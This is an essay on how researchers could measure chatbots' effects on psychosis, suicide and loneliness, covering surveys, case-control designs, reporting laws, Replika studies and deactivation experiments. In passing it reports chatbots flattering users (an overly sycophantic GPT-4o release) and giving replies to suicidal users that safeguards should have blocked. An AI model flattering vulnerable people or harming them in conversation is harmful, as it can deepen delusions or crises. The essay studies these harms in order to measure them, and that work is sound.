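Many people who become delusional never see a psychiatrist. In *In Search Of AI Psychosis* (2025), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander tried to reach them through their friends. He asked readers to take a survey without telling them the subject, and 4,156 did. They reported whether they or anyone close to them, meaning family, co-workers and their 100 closest friends, had shown signs of AI psychosis. Alexander assumed that each reader had 150 such people, which gave:

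4,156 × 150 = 623,400 people, among whom readers reported 77 cases, or about 1 in 8,000

Since chatbots had been popular for only about a year, he treated this as a yearly rate and rounded it to 1 in 10,000. To test the method, he also asked readers how many people close to them were named Michael or had an identical twin. Their answers gave estimates of 1.2 percent for Michaels and 0.3 percent for twins, close to the known figures of 1.3 and 0.4 percent.

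This check suggests that 150 was a reasonable guess. But people know whether a friend is called Michael, while they may not know if a friend is psychotic, and are even less likely to know if he spends his nights with a chatbot. They may also blame a chatbot for an illness that had other causes. The check can't detect either mistake.

Alexander then sorted the 60 clearest cases by what readers had written about them:

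- 19 people already had a psychotic illness.
- 19 had other risk factors, such as drug use or an obsession with conspiracy theories.
- 16 had taken up strange ideas but were not clearly psychotic.
- 6 had no known risk factor and had become fully psychotic.

He estimated the strict rate at 1 in 100,000 a year by counting only the last group, which was a tenth of the total. With only six cases, chance alone could make that estimate too high or too low by a factor of two or more.

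The strict definition is also wrong for measuring harm, because it would exclude a woman with well-controlled bipolar disorder even if a chatbot triggered her mania. The loose definition would include her, but also people who would have relapsed anyway. The rate of psychosis that chatbots *cause* could lie between the two figures or below both. If it were 1 in 100,000 a year, it would add about 4 percent to the usual number of new psychotic disorders, which would be very hard to notice in national statistics.

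Surveys of clinicians produce much larger percentages, mainly because they count clinicians rather than patients. The American Psychological Association's *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals* reports an April 2026 survey in which 15 percent of psychologists whose patients had ongoing conversations with chatbots said that patients were developing distorted thinking or delusions. If each psychologist saw 50 patients and those 15 percent had one such patient each, only 0.3 percent of their patients would be affected. "Distorted thinking" is also a broad term that therapists apply to ordinary depression. Just 6.3 percent of the psychologists invited completed the survey, so those with a worrying patient may be over-represented. A larger share, 68 percent, had patients who felt supported or validated by a chatbot, although feeling validated does not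 benefit someone with a delusion.

A smaller survey is harder to interpret. JMIR Publications' *The Society of Digital Psychiatry AI Psychosis Survey Results* (2026) reports that 31 of 93 members said yes when asked whether they had treated anyone whose beliefs or symptoms had been influenced by AI. The published table labels the same 31 as having encountered a person using AI for mental health purposes. These are very different experiences, and the results don't show which one the members meant.

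Some clinicians see unusually many cases because of who is referred to them. According to Becker's Behavioral Health, a forensic psychiatrist in California said chatbots had featured in two of about 30 evaluations in a year. Courts and lawyers send forensic psychiatrists people who are already in serious trouble, so her rate of about 7 percent can't be used to estimate the risk for users in general.

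| Attempt | Cases | People among whom they occurred | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish records, all possible harms | 38 | 53,974 psychiatric patients, almost 3 years | 1 in 1,400 |
| Danish records, delusions only | 11 | The same patients | 1 in 4,900 |
| Bergson and colleagues, worsened psychosis | 28 | 215,712 patients, over 3 years | 1 in 7,700 |
| Alexander, loose definition | 77 | 623,400 relatives, friends and co-workers, about 1 year | 1 in 8,000 |
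| Alexander, strict definition | About a tenth of those | The same people | About 1 in 100,000 |

The middle three rates are similar, but this is weak evidence that they are accurate, because psychiatric patients should be at far higher risk than a blogger's friends, and the records cover a period about three times as long. If Alexander's loose rate is right, the records probably miss most cases. If the records are nearly complete, his readers must have counted many people whom a doctor would not have. Both errors are likely to some extent. None of these attempts produced a rate for suicide.

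### Comparing users who died with users who did not

For rare events, it is much more efficient to start with the people who had them. At a rate of 14 per 100,000, researchers would have to follow 7 million people for a year to observe 1,000 suicides. A case-control study would instead take 1,000 users who had already died and compare them with similar users who had not. It would work roughly like this:

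1. Researchers identify suicides from death records and find out which of these people used a chatbot.
2. For each person who died, they choose one or more living users of the same age, sex, region and psychiatric history.
3. They obtain both people's chat logs for the months before the death, with permission from the relatives and from the living users.
4. Reviewers who don't know which users died classify how each person used the chatbot and how it replied.
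5. The researchers compare how common each pattern was in the two groups.

Researchers need to collect logs for both groups in the same way. If bereaved parents search a phone thoroughly while living users fill in a short questionnaire, chatbot use will look more common among the dead.

The main bias is again reverse causation, because a worsening illness increases chatbot use. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, point out that existing or unrecognised symptoms may drive unhealthy use, which may then make the illness worse. In an invented example, chatbots have no effect on anyone, but 10 percent of severely depressed people use them heavily, compared with 2 percent of everyone else. Heavy use would then be associated with severe depression without causing it.

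| | Users who died | Living users |
|---|---|---|
| Severely depressed | 500, of whom 50 are heavy users | 50, of whom 5 are heavy users |
| Not severely depressed | 500, of whom 10 are heavy users | 950, of whom 19 are heavy users |
| All heavy users | 60 of 1,000 | 24 of 1,000 |

The odds of heavy use are 2.6 times as high among those who died, even though the chatbot caused none of the deaths. Matching depressed people with other depressed people would remove this false association, because within each row heavy use is equally common among those who died and those who did not. But medical records rarely show that someone's depression got much worse in the past few days, which may be when the person started using the chatbot heavily.

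Researchers could reduce this problem by comparing replies instead of hours of use. Among users who told a chatbot that they wanted to die, they could check whether those who later died by suicide were more likely to have received a reply that the chatbot's safeguards should have blocked. Illness probably affects how much people type more than it affects what the chatbot answers, though it would still have some effect on the answers because a desperate person may keep asking after a refusal, as Rottenberg did. The comparison would give some indication of how much a better chatbot could help.

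### Comparing weeks in the same person's life

If researchers compare a person's weeks of heavy chatbot use with the same person's weeks of light use, they don't need to measure genes, childhood or personality, because these are the same in both. The same is true of a family history of bipolar disorder.

In a hypothetical study, 200 people each had one psychiatric admission during a year, with 10 weeks of heavy chatbot use and 40 of light use. If use had nothing to do with admission, a fifth of the admissions, 40, should fall in heavy-use weeks. If 80 did, the weekly admission rate would be about 2.7 times as high in those weeks as in light-use weeks. This comparison uses only people who were admitted, so the study needs far fewer participants than a trial.

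To study deaths, researchers can compare only periods before the death, such as the last month of a person's life and an earlier month. *Clinician-recalled quoted speech in electronic health records and risk of suicide attempt* (Jayasinghe, Bittar and colleagues, 2020) used this method, called a case-crossover design, on a different subject. It examined the records of 1,503 people in South London who were hospitalised after suicide attempts, and compared how often clinicians quoted the patients' own words in the 30 days before admission and in an earlier period. A chatbot study could compare hours of use or kinds of reply instead.

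The design works less well for chatbots because most people now use them more every year. The last month will tend to show more use than an earlier one even if nothing is wrong. Researchers can correct for this by measuring how much use grew over the same months among similar people who came to no harm.

Worsening illness is a harder problem here than in a comparison between people, because it changes from week to week and the design doesn't control for it. A man who is becoming manic sleeps less, so he has more time for everything, including ChatGPT. If daily sleep records exist, the order of events helps a little. A rise in night-time use before any loss of sleep would be more suspicious than one after it. Researchers could also check an activity that nobody suspects of causing mania, such as searching for train times. If that rose as much as his chatbot use in the same week, the extra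 waking hours would probably explain both increases.

### Linking logs to health and death records

Both designs require linking chat logs to medical outcomes. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system for this, and Østergaard is one of the researchers behind it. Clinicians would submit short reports of suspected cases and invite patients to donate their transcripts. Ideally, researchers would then link these to admissions, medication changes and self-harm in the patients' health records. Morrin and colleagues hope this would move the debate "from anecdotes to denominators and effect sizes".

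A system that starts with suspected cases can't by itself show how common severe harm is, because it includes nobody who used a chatbot and stayed well. To estimate that, researchers would have to recruit ordinary users before any harm had occurred. Participants would let the chatbot company copy their logs to a secure research centre, which would match the logs to hospital and death records and follow the users for several years. A country like Denmark, where health services keep good central records, would be a good place to start. Because the records are dated, researchers could take people with the same diagnoses and prescriptions up to a given month and compare those who then began to use a chatbot heavily with those who didn't.

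Requiring consent also biases the sample. People who think they are under surveillance won't share their messages, and neither will many people who are ashamed of theirs. If the people in most danger refuse, researchers will undercount harms. They could at least estimate how serious this bias is by comparing total deaths among people who agreed and people who refused, if the law allowed them to count deaths in the second group anonymously.

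Worsening illness would still be a problem, though a smaller one. In the Vanderbilt study, 25 of the 28 patients whose psychosis had worsened had a history of psychiatric medication, so their records contained something to adjust for. But symptoms usually begin before anyone records them, and a person could become a heavy user in the meantime. Morrin and colleagues warn that nobody can reliably infer a person's mental state from a transcript, because people in very different states can type similar things. They recommend asking users directly about changes in certainty, sleep and the urge to continue. Asking short questions like these every week could narrow the gap between the first symptoms and the first medical record.

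A study comparing suicide deaths would also need to be very large. Among 100,000 volunteers, about 14 would die by suicide in a year, which is too few to compare. Among a million volunteers followed for five years, about 700 would die by suicide. Suicide attempts and psychiatric admissions are much more common, so a study of realistic size should start with those.

### What drug safety reporting can and cannot offer

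Medicine has faced the same problem with drug side effects. Many are too rare to appear in trials, so regulators ask doctors and patients to report suspected ones after a drug goes on sale. These reports can point to a possible problem, but they can't establish how often it happens, because nobody knows how many cases go unreported and some reported cases weren't caused by the drug. Researchers then estimate the rate with the kinds of study described above.

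In Stuff (2026), a psychiatrist compares chatbots to thalidomide, a drug that caused birth defects. Individual reports came first, epidemiologists confirmed the link later, and the disaster led to modern drug safety systems. The comparison is a fair argument for taking early reports seriously. But thalidomide caused unusual malformations, so a few cases were enough to alarm doctors. Suicide and psychosis are common and have many causes, so a chatbot could raise their rates considerably without any single case looking unusual.

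Reports would be more useful for comparing products. If one chatbot had a tenth of the users but half of the reported delusions, investigators would have good reason to look at it first. They would need to know the model version, the dates and how long the person had used the chatbot, details that news stories don't reliably include. Olisaeloka and colleagues want chatbot regulation to include adverse event reporting, but there doesn't seem to be a chatbot equivalent of the drug reporting systems yet.

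Existing AI incident registries are a poor substitute because they rely heavily on the news. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs one of the best known. One of its entries, *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), covers the Danish records study itself. An AI-generated explanation on the page classifies the study as an incident because chatbot use "has directly led to" worsening mental health and even suicides, a causal claim that the Danish researchers declined to make. A count of the registry's entries would therefore include the study as one more harm, on top of any news stories about the same patients.

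### What companies will have to report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), now law, appears to fill the gap. It requires operators of companion chatbots to report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention every year from 1 July 2027, and the office must publish the data. The law defines a companion chatbot as one that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, and it exempts bots that serve only purposes such as customer service or productivity, so it may well cover ChatGPT.

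The only number operators must report is how many times they referred users to a crisis service in the previous calendar year. Apart from this number, the report must contain only a description of their procedures for responding to suicidal thoughts.

A count of referrals is a very poor measure of harm. If OpenAI is right that ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times, such a report could include more than 100 referrals from his conversations without recording his death. A company's count might double because more users were in distress, because it had more users overall, or because its detector had become more sensitive, so a company could look worse after getting better at detecting danger.

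An earlier draft would have produced more useful data. According to a legislative analysis of the July 2025 version, California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025), operators would have had to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often a chatbot raised the subject itself. They would also have had to undergo regular independent audits. Technology trade groups objected that the reporting and audits would add significant costs for general-purpose chatbots without much benefit to users. None of the three requirements remained in the bill the governor signed. The final law still requires operators to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but they don't have to report the results.

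Other states have made small changes to this model. The law firm Miller Nash reports that Oregon and Washington require companies to publish the information online instead of sending it to an agency. Oregon also asks companies to explain how clinical best practice guides the chatbot when someone keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after a referral. This addresses conversations that continued after the helpline number appeared, as Raine's and Rottenberg's did, but a description of the policy doesn't show how often it failed.

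California went further for children in September 2026 with Adam's Law, named after Raine. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the law could become a national standard. *California Made Chatbot Safety Auditable* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that operators will have to assess risks to children before they release new products. Such assessments may prevent some harm, but nobody can count deaths or psychiatric admissions before a product is in use.

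OpenAI's weekly estimates don't include how many different people it flags in a year or how often the flags are wrong. A national law could require these figures, along with the number of users by age group, without exposing anyone's messages. Companies could also send scrambled account identifiers to a statistics office, which would match them to death records and publish only totals, so neither side would see the other's files. Coroners could check for chatbot conversations in every suicide they investigate, even when the family suspects nothing.

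## Studies that could measure the average effect at scale

An effect on average wellbeing is easier to measure than an effect on deaths, because every participant has a wellbeing score and almost nobody has a fatal crisis. In the completed trials, researchers assigned participants fairly light use for at most a few weeks. To learn the effects of months of freely chosen use, some researchers have studied records that people leave online.

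### A year of Reddit posts before and after Replika

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, found 3,451 people who had written "my Replika" or "my Rep" in the main Replika forum on Reddit. They treated the date of each person's first post or comment in any Replika forum as the starting date, and collected everything that person had written on Reddit in the year before and the year after.

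The researchers built three comparison groups: people who posted about ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini; people who posted about voice assistants such as Alexa; and people who posted about films or cute animals. They used earlier posts to estimate how likely each person was to become a Replika poster, and compared only people with similar likelihoods. This left 1,984 of the Replika users. They then subtracted the change in each comparison group from the change among Replika users, a method called difference-in-differences. This should remove the effect of anything that made Reddit users in general gloomier that year.

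Software classified each post by whether it resembled posts in forums about loneliness, depression and similar problems. The table shows the extra change among Replika users. The paper reports these figures as percentages, but they are probably percentage-point changes in the share of posts (first four rows) and the share of words (last row).

| Outcome | Compared with users of general-purpose chatbots | Compared with voice assistant users | Compared with other Reddit users |
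|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | +0.58 | +0.58 | +0.44 |
| Depression | +1.28 | +1.83 | +1.67 |
| Suicidal thoughts | +1.39 | +0.95 | +0.61 |
| Anxiety | +0.68 | +0.28 (not significant) | +0.54 |
| Words about other people | +0.48 | +0.74 | +0.76 |

On this reading, there was one extra post with signs of suicidal thoughts for every 72 to 164 posts. The result in the last row is more encouraging. Replika users also expressed more grief than the first two comparison groups. Yuan and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the chatbot helps people put difficult feelings into words, but it could also mean that the users had more to grieve about. The 18 people the researchers interviewed also had mixed experiences. One had used a chatbot character to rehearse a difficult conversation with a friend, and another no longer felt a need for friends.

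The main weakness is that people may start using Replika because their lives are changing. A man whose wife leaves in March might download Replika in April and write sad posts for the rest of the year, as he would have done without it. Matching doesn't solve this if it pairs him with someone who was equally cheerful over the previous year and is still married. Yuan and colleagues checked that the groups had followed similar trends beforehand, but that check would miss the effect of a sudden separation.

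The words in people's posts are also a doubtful measure of their wellbeing. By definition, nobody in the Replika group had posted in a Replika forum before the starting date, so only the second year contains such posts. A post about missing a companion reads much like one from a loneliness forum, even if its writer is no lonelier than before. Most of the difference in loneliness also came from changes in the comparison groups. In the paper's summary of average changes, loneliness fell by 0.30 to 0.47 in those groups and rose by only 0.03 among Replika users. Replika may have prevented a similar fall, or the groups may have differed in some way that the matching didn't account for.

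### When a company changes or withdraws a chatbot

In a natural experiment, the timing of a change in chatbot use depends on an outside event rather than on something in the user's own life, such as a spouse leaving. Chatbot companies have caused several such events.

In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. The company removed erotic roleplay for users everywhere, and companions that used to flirt back began to answer "let's change the subject". *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) analysed 12,793 Reddit posts from that January and February. After the removal, negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141 a day, and posts mentioning mental health problems rose from 4 in total (0.13 percent) to 63 (0.65 percent). Tone did not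 shift this way in the same weeks of 2022 or after a different Replika update, so neither the season nor a general dislike of updates explains the change.

The number of posts per day quadrupled, which is good evidence that the removal upset a lot of people, but it doesn't show how many users were harmed. Replika also made the change worldwide, so there was no comparison group of unaffected users. De Freitas and colleagues accept that this part of their work can't establish causation. In a separate experiment, they asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update. Those who imagined that their companion had turned cold expected to mourn far more than those who imagined no change (51 against 8 on a 100-point scale). That comparison was randomized, but people often predict their own feelings badly.

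The same episode gives another reason to doubt the Reddit study. Replika forums received 9,721 posts in the rest of that February, equal to a fifth of the number Yuan and colleagues searched from a 25-month period. The two sets of forums don't match exactly, but many people may have first posted because Replika had just changed. The year the study treats as before they used Replika would then include months of use, and the year after would begin with the loss they felt when it changed.

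OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o set off a similar protest. OpenAI removed the model in August 2025, restored it after users objected, and retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 with about two weeks' notice (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). Wu collected 61,846 posts with the hashtag #keep4o and classified why people wanted to keep the model. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) quotes a user for whom switching models was "like meeting a new person". *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) treats the August replacement as a natural experiment, but it is about attachment and backlash. None of this work appears to have tracked the same users' wellbeing before and after the change.

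Two less famous changes might have been more informative, because they altered the chatbot's behaviour without taking away the whole product. In April 2025 OpenAI released an overly flattering version of GPT-4o and rolled it back, and by that September ChatGPT could switch to another model in the middle of an emotional conversation. OpenAI should be able to identify the affected users from its logs, but a study would also have needed their wellbeing scores from before the changes.

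Character.AI's age limit comes closest to allowing a proper comparison. According to *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), under-18s could no longer have open-ended conversations with its characters from 25 November 2025. Users who had just turned 18 kept access but should otherwise be much like those a few weeks younger, so researchers could compare the two groups' wellbeing, a method known as regression discontinuity. There doesn't seem to be a published study of this kind.

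Such a study would have to allow for evasion. Character.AI enforced its age rules weakly, and young people apparently still got in with false birthdays. Others left for different reasons. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) quotes a user who stopped over privacy concerns when the platform asked to verify their face. The result would also apply only to people aged about 18, and a 13-year-old might react quite differently.

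National bans have the same problem to a greater degree, and researchers can't measure the effects of chatbot use with a ban that hardly reduces it. *Beyond Code* (2025) used Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT to study software developers, and warns that people who got around the ban with a VPN would make the ban's effect look too small. *Where there's a will there's a way* (Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy, 2024) estimated ChatGPT use from the wording of scientific papers and found 7.7 percent more use in countries where OpenAI does not offer the service, such as China and Russia.

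Outages affect all users at once and are hard to evade, but they usually last only hours, which is too short for anyone to rebuild a friendship or fall into a depression. The many posts during Character.AI's outages showed that some users missed it badly while it was down.

### Why losing a companion differs from never having had one

Even a perfect study of a withdrawal would measure the effect of losing a chatbot, which is not simply the reverse of the effect of getting one. Someone who gives up coffee may have headaches for a week, but that doesn't mean coffee had been preventing headaches.

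A hypothetical woman scores 50 on a 100-point loneliness scale and would stay there without a chatbot. After a year with a companion chatbot, she sees her friends less and scores 55. The company then withdraws the chatbot, and her score jumps to 70 before returning to 55 once her grief has passed. A researcher who compared the weeks before and after the withdrawal would conclude that the chatbot had been lowering her loneliness by 15 points, when it had actually raised it by 5. A researcher who measured her loneliness after the grief had passed, but before she had rebuilt her friendships, would find no effect.

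The grief may be hard to measure as well. *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026) describes it as comparable to bereavement and notes that other people seldom recognise it as legitimate, so users may play it down. The grief is a real harm, and a company that sells companionship and then withdraws it bears some responsibility. But we can't tell from this grief whether a lonely person should start using a companion chatbot.

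### Paying people to stop

Yuan and colleagues seem too pessimistic in arguing that assigning companion chatbots at random would be neither practical nor ethical, since Guingrich and Graziano's trial had already assigned people to use Replika. Researchers could also start with people who already use chatbots and randomly choose who takes a break.

The best model for such a study comes from research on social media. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment run with Meta before the 2020 American election. The researchers randomly offered 27 percent of participants $150 to stay off Facebook or Instagram for six weeks, and offered the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week. Because both groups took a break, participants had reason to feel they were in the same kind of study, which reduces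 differences between the groups in expectations and dropout.

Leaving Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 SD. Leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041 SD, but this result was not significant after the researchers corrected for testing many outcomes. The effects are small, about a fifth of what an average psychological intervention achieves, and were detectable only because the study had 35,442 participants. The researchers also recorded what some participants did instead. About three quarters of the time freed from Facebook, and all of the time freed from Instagram, went to other apps. The study therefore came closer to comparing Facebook with apps such as TikTok and YouTube than with offline activities such as dinner with friends.

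*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the same design with 625 American ChatGPT users. The researchers assigned half to give up AI assistants for 14 days and half for one day. They used a browser extension to block 36 web addresses and checked each person's ChatGPT account for messages from other devices.

Over the two weeks, loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the group with the long break (confidence interval roughly −0.19 to −0.01, inferred from the p-value). This group also reported seeing more people in person. Their emotional state and broader wellbeing did not change significantly. Two weeks after the experiment, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 SD.

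This is the most direct evidence so far on what existing users gain or lose by stopping, but several things make it uncertain. In the short-break group, 26 percent dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14 percent in the other group. If the people who skipped the survey were out with friends, the remaining responses would make the short-break group look lonelier than it was. The researchers planned a sample large enough to detect an effect of 0.3 SD, and when a study this small finds a weaker effect that is only just significant, the estimate is often too high. Participants also knew what they had given up and for how long, which may have affected their answers.

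Most participants (84 percent) used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and only 3.2 percent of the topics in their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some reported asking relatives or colleagues things they would normally have asked the chatbot. If the effect is real, it may come more from practical questions, such as those about recipes or work, than from emotional conversations. The experiment measures the effect of giving up chatbots altogether, so it can't show whether *emotional* use makes people lonelier.

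A larger version for emotional users could work like this:

1. Researchers recruit several thousand people who regularly talk to a chatbot about personal matters, and survey their wellbeing.
2. They randomly pay half of them to stay off all chatbots for 12 weeks, and the other half for only the first week.
3. Software blocks the chatbots on phones as well as computers and records any use that gets through.
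4. Everyone answers the same surveys during the break and three months after it, including people who gave in and went back.
5. The researchers compare the two groups as assigned, and then adjust for how much their use really differed.

The number of people needed depends on the size of the effect. For an 80 percent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 percent significance level:

people per group ≈ 15.7 ÷ (effect in SD)²

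Detecting an effect of 0.05 SD, about the size of the Facebook result, requires about 6,300 people per group. Some people will break their promise, which shrinks the difference between the groups. In the Facebook study, the offer reduced use by 87 percent as much as perfect compliance would have. At that rate, the difference would be 0.87 × 0.05 SD, and each group would need about 8,300 people. Adjusting for wellbeing at the start could roughly halve these numbers if people's first and last scores are closely related, although dropouts would raise them again.

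At the $40 a week that Zhao and colleagues paid, a 12-week break for 8,300 people would cost about $4 million, and the other group's short break another $330,000. Some users would refuse at that price. *What is Generative AI Worth?*, a working paper on American adults, estimates that in March 2026 people would have needed $124.50 on average to give up chatbots for a month, but the median was only $11.40, so a minority must want very large sums. If they are the people who depend most on a chatbot for comfort, the study would miss them. Factors other than willingness could also narrow the sample, since fewer than one in a hundred people invited to the Facebook study completed it.

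Twelve weeks would let researchers see whether an early dip caused by grief passes, and would give people some time to revive neglected friendships. A smaller University of Calgary project, *How AI Chatbots Affect Cognition, Behavior, and Physiology across Access/Abstinence Phases*, takes volunteers through normal use, a block they can bypass, a full block and a return to normal use, all in about two weeks. Its frequent measurements could show how quickly people adjust, but two weeks is too short to show how they fare after adjusting.

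### Encouraging people to start

Someone deciding whether to start using a chatbot needs to know the effect of starting. Researchers can study this by offering randomly chosen people an encouragement, such as six free months of a companion chatbot, and letting them decide whether to use it. Employers have already randomized access to AI for work. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a six-month experiment in which half of 7,137 workers received an AI tool inside their usual office software. A university or health insurer could run a similar lottery for a chatbot that people use for company or advice.

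Researchers would survey everyone before the offer, record who uses a chatbot emotionally, and survey everyone again six months later. Comparing users with non-users at that point would bring back the old selection problem, so they would instead compare everyone who got the offer with everyone who didn't:

effect of use = difference in wellbeing between the groups ÷ difference in use between the groups

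If 50 percent of the encouraged group use a chatbot emotionally, compared with 30 percent of the others, the difference in use is 0.20. If the encouraged group's wellbeing is 0.01 SD higher, the estimated effect of use is 0.01 ÷ 0.20 = 0.05 SD. The division is needed because the encouragement changed the behaviour of only a fifth of the group, so it could have changed wellbeing only in that fifth. The same calculation would work for the Character.AI age limit, with people just under 18 in place of the encouraged group.

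Detecting such a diluted difference takes far more people:

15.7 ÷ (0.20 × 0.05)² = 157,000 people per group

If an offer raises use by a fifth as much as perfect assignment would, the study requires 25 times as many participants. A more persuasive offer that raised use by 50 percentage points would require about 25,000 people per group.

The formula also assumes that the offer affects wellbeing only through chatbot use. But receiving a free subscription might itself improve people's mood, and an advertisement that asks whether they are lonely might prompt them to call a relative. Dividing by 0.20 multiplies any such effect by five, so a 0.005 SD improvement from the gift alone would look like a 0.025 SD benefit from the chatbot. To reduce this risk, researchers could give the other group a gift of equal value, such as a music subscription, though music might also affect mood.

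The estimate applies to people who use a chatbot because of the offer. They may be only mildly curious. Someone who finds a companion chatbot on her own during a personal crisis might benefit more or be in more danger.

### Varying the chatbot inside a live product

A chatbot company can avoid most of this dilution by changing the chatbot instead of the user. It could work as follows:

1. The company and outside researchers choose a behaviour to test. For example, one version might suggest going to bed or phoning a friend when a personal conversation runs past midnight, while the other carries on as usual.
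2. Users who agree to take part get one version at random and keep it for six months on all their devices.
3. An independent survey organisation asks about their wellbeing at the start and after three and six months. It contacts them by email, so that people who have stopped using the product can answer too.
4. The researchers compare everyone by the version they were assigned, whether or not they kept using it.

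Because nearly everyone who keeps using the product gets the assigned version, about 6,300 completed surveys per group would again be enough to detect a difference of 0.05 SD. If only 5 percent of invited users complete the last survey, the company would need to invite 126,000 people per group, a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's audience. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the effects of warm and cold versions on emotional health differed by no more than about 0.05 SD, so a realistic difference might be 0.02 SD. To detect a difference that small, the company would need about 39,000 people per group to complete the survey, far more than in any trial so far but feasible inside a popular product.

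An effect is much harder to detect when the sample includes many users who don't experience it. If a change affects only the one user in a hundred who talks to the chatbot about deeply personal things, an effect of 0.05 SD on them becomes an average of 0.0005 SD across all users. Detecting that would take about 63 million completed surveys per group, so a company that tested the change on everyone and found no effect would have learned very little. If it first used past conversations to identify that 1% of users, and then randomized only them, it would again need 6,300 per group.

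The company also has to measure how the chatbot affects users' well-being. The number of messages and length of visits are easy to record, but a version that keeps a lonely man talking until three in the morning would score well on both even if it made him feel worse.

Like the MIT and OpenAI trial, this experiment can only compare one version of a chatbot with another.

### Which study to run first

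The table ranks the designs by how much each would add to what is known about the average effect, given its cost and the chance that someone will run it.

| Design | Effect it identifies | People per group to detect 0.05 SD | Cost | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Paying people to stop | Stopping, among people willing to stop | 8,300 | About $4 million in payments | Outside researchers could start now |
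| 2. Varying a live product | One version compared with another | 6,300 | Low for the company | Needs the company |
| 3. Encouraging people to start | Starting, among people the offer persuades | 157,000 | High, mainly for surveys | Needs a very large partner |
| 4. An age limit | Losing access at about 18 | Depends on how much the limit reduces use | Low | Needs company data and earlier wellbeing surveys |
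| 5. Matched social media posts | A change that may have other causes | Not comparable | Very low | Already done |

A study that encourages people to start using a chatbot would answer the question best, because it measures the effect of starting and involves no withdrawal. But it would need 157,000 people per group, and it is hard to imagine anyone funding that soon. Paying people to stop using chatbots is the better choice for a research funder. This design compares chatbot use with no use, and both the experience with Facebook and the smaller ChatGPT study show that it can be done.

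A company should start with the second design, partly because it can act on the result. If one version leaves people slightly happier after six months, the company can give it to everyone, but it is unlikely to close the product over a bad result from the first design. Age limits and other product changes are also worth studying, but researchers have to survey people before the change, and companies rarely announce their plans early enough.

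The matched posts rank last because a larger sample wouldn't remove the bias. When Allcott and colleagues tested standard non-randomized methods on their own data, the estimates differed from the experiment's in unpredictable directions, so there was no simple way to correct them.

### Consent and people at risk

Participants in all three experiments should know that they are in a study of wellbeing and can leave at any time. In a live product, a clause in the terms of service would not be enough. The company can ask users for permission to vary the chatbot's manner without revealing which version they have, then explain the difference afterwards. Asking will make the sample less representative, but people telling a chatbot about their divorce have a strong claim to know that someone is experimenting with its replies.

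Companies already change emotional conversations for everyone at once, as OpenAI did with the flattering version of GPT-4o. If a company first gave a new version to a random half of consenting users, it could measure the effect by comparing the two halves. Some people will object to any experiment on emotional conversations, but this one would expose fewer people to an untested change than releasing it to everyone.

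A study that pays people to stop using a chatbot could take away the only thing a suicidal person confides in, so it would have to screen for suicidal thoughts, offer human support, and let people return to the chatbot without losing the payment they had already earned. An experiment on a live chatbot should give everyone the best available response to a crisis and vary only the chatbot's other behaviour. An independent board should see the results as they arrive and be able to stop the study.

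### Models that change and friends who never signed up

A company can replace a model before a six-month study of it ends. It could keep participants on the original version, but this becomes harder to justify if a safer one appears. Companies could instead withhold each new model from a small random group of consenting users for three months, though urgent safety fixes should still go to everyone. Each release would then provide an estimate of whether the new model was better or worse for people than the previous one, and after several releases researchers could see whether the effects were drifting in one direction.

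Researchers also need old models to stay available for testing. According to Wu, OpenAI has not kept a fixed copy of the later version of GPT-4o available to developers, and the most recent copy they can use dates from November 2024. Outsiders therefore can't run new tests on the version that people campaigned to keep.

The sample sizes above don't include users' family and friends. If a woman stops confiding in her brother because she has a chatbot, he may become lonelier, or he may be relieved that she no longer calls late at night. A study that surveys only her would not measure either effect. The simplest remedy is for researchers to ask participants to name a partner or friend, then survey that person too, with their consent.

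If many people in one place use chatbots, the effects could also build on one another, as when a student knocks on doors in a hall of residence and finds everyone talking to a companion. To capture this, researchers would randomize whole halls or schools. That takes more people, because those who live together tend to be alike:

increase in sample = 1 + (people per hall − 1) × similarity within halls

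With 50 people per hall and a correlation of 0.02 between hallmates, the study would need about twice as many participants. A study that pays people to stop would then need more than 16,000 per group. The larger study may still be worth the expense for teenagers, whose friends are often deciding whether to use the same apps.

### Independent access to company data

Outside researchers need to know which version of the chatbot each participant had, how much they used it and, with their permission, roughly what they talked about. The main example of such work on emotional use so far is the collaboration between OpenAI and MIT. Phang and colleagues report that researchers analysed 31,857 conversations from its trial alongside participants' survey answers. Because OpenAI employees took part, readers have to trust that the company would have allowed an embarrassing result to be published.

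Meta accepted stricter terms for the Facebook and Instagram study. The academics took no payment from the company and had the final say over the plan, the analysis and the text. Meta could not block publication. An outside organisation ran the main surveys, and the researchers submitted their plan before the final survey began. However, some of the researchers were Meta employees. The study also needed Meta's agreement, so these terms do not help when a company declines to take part.

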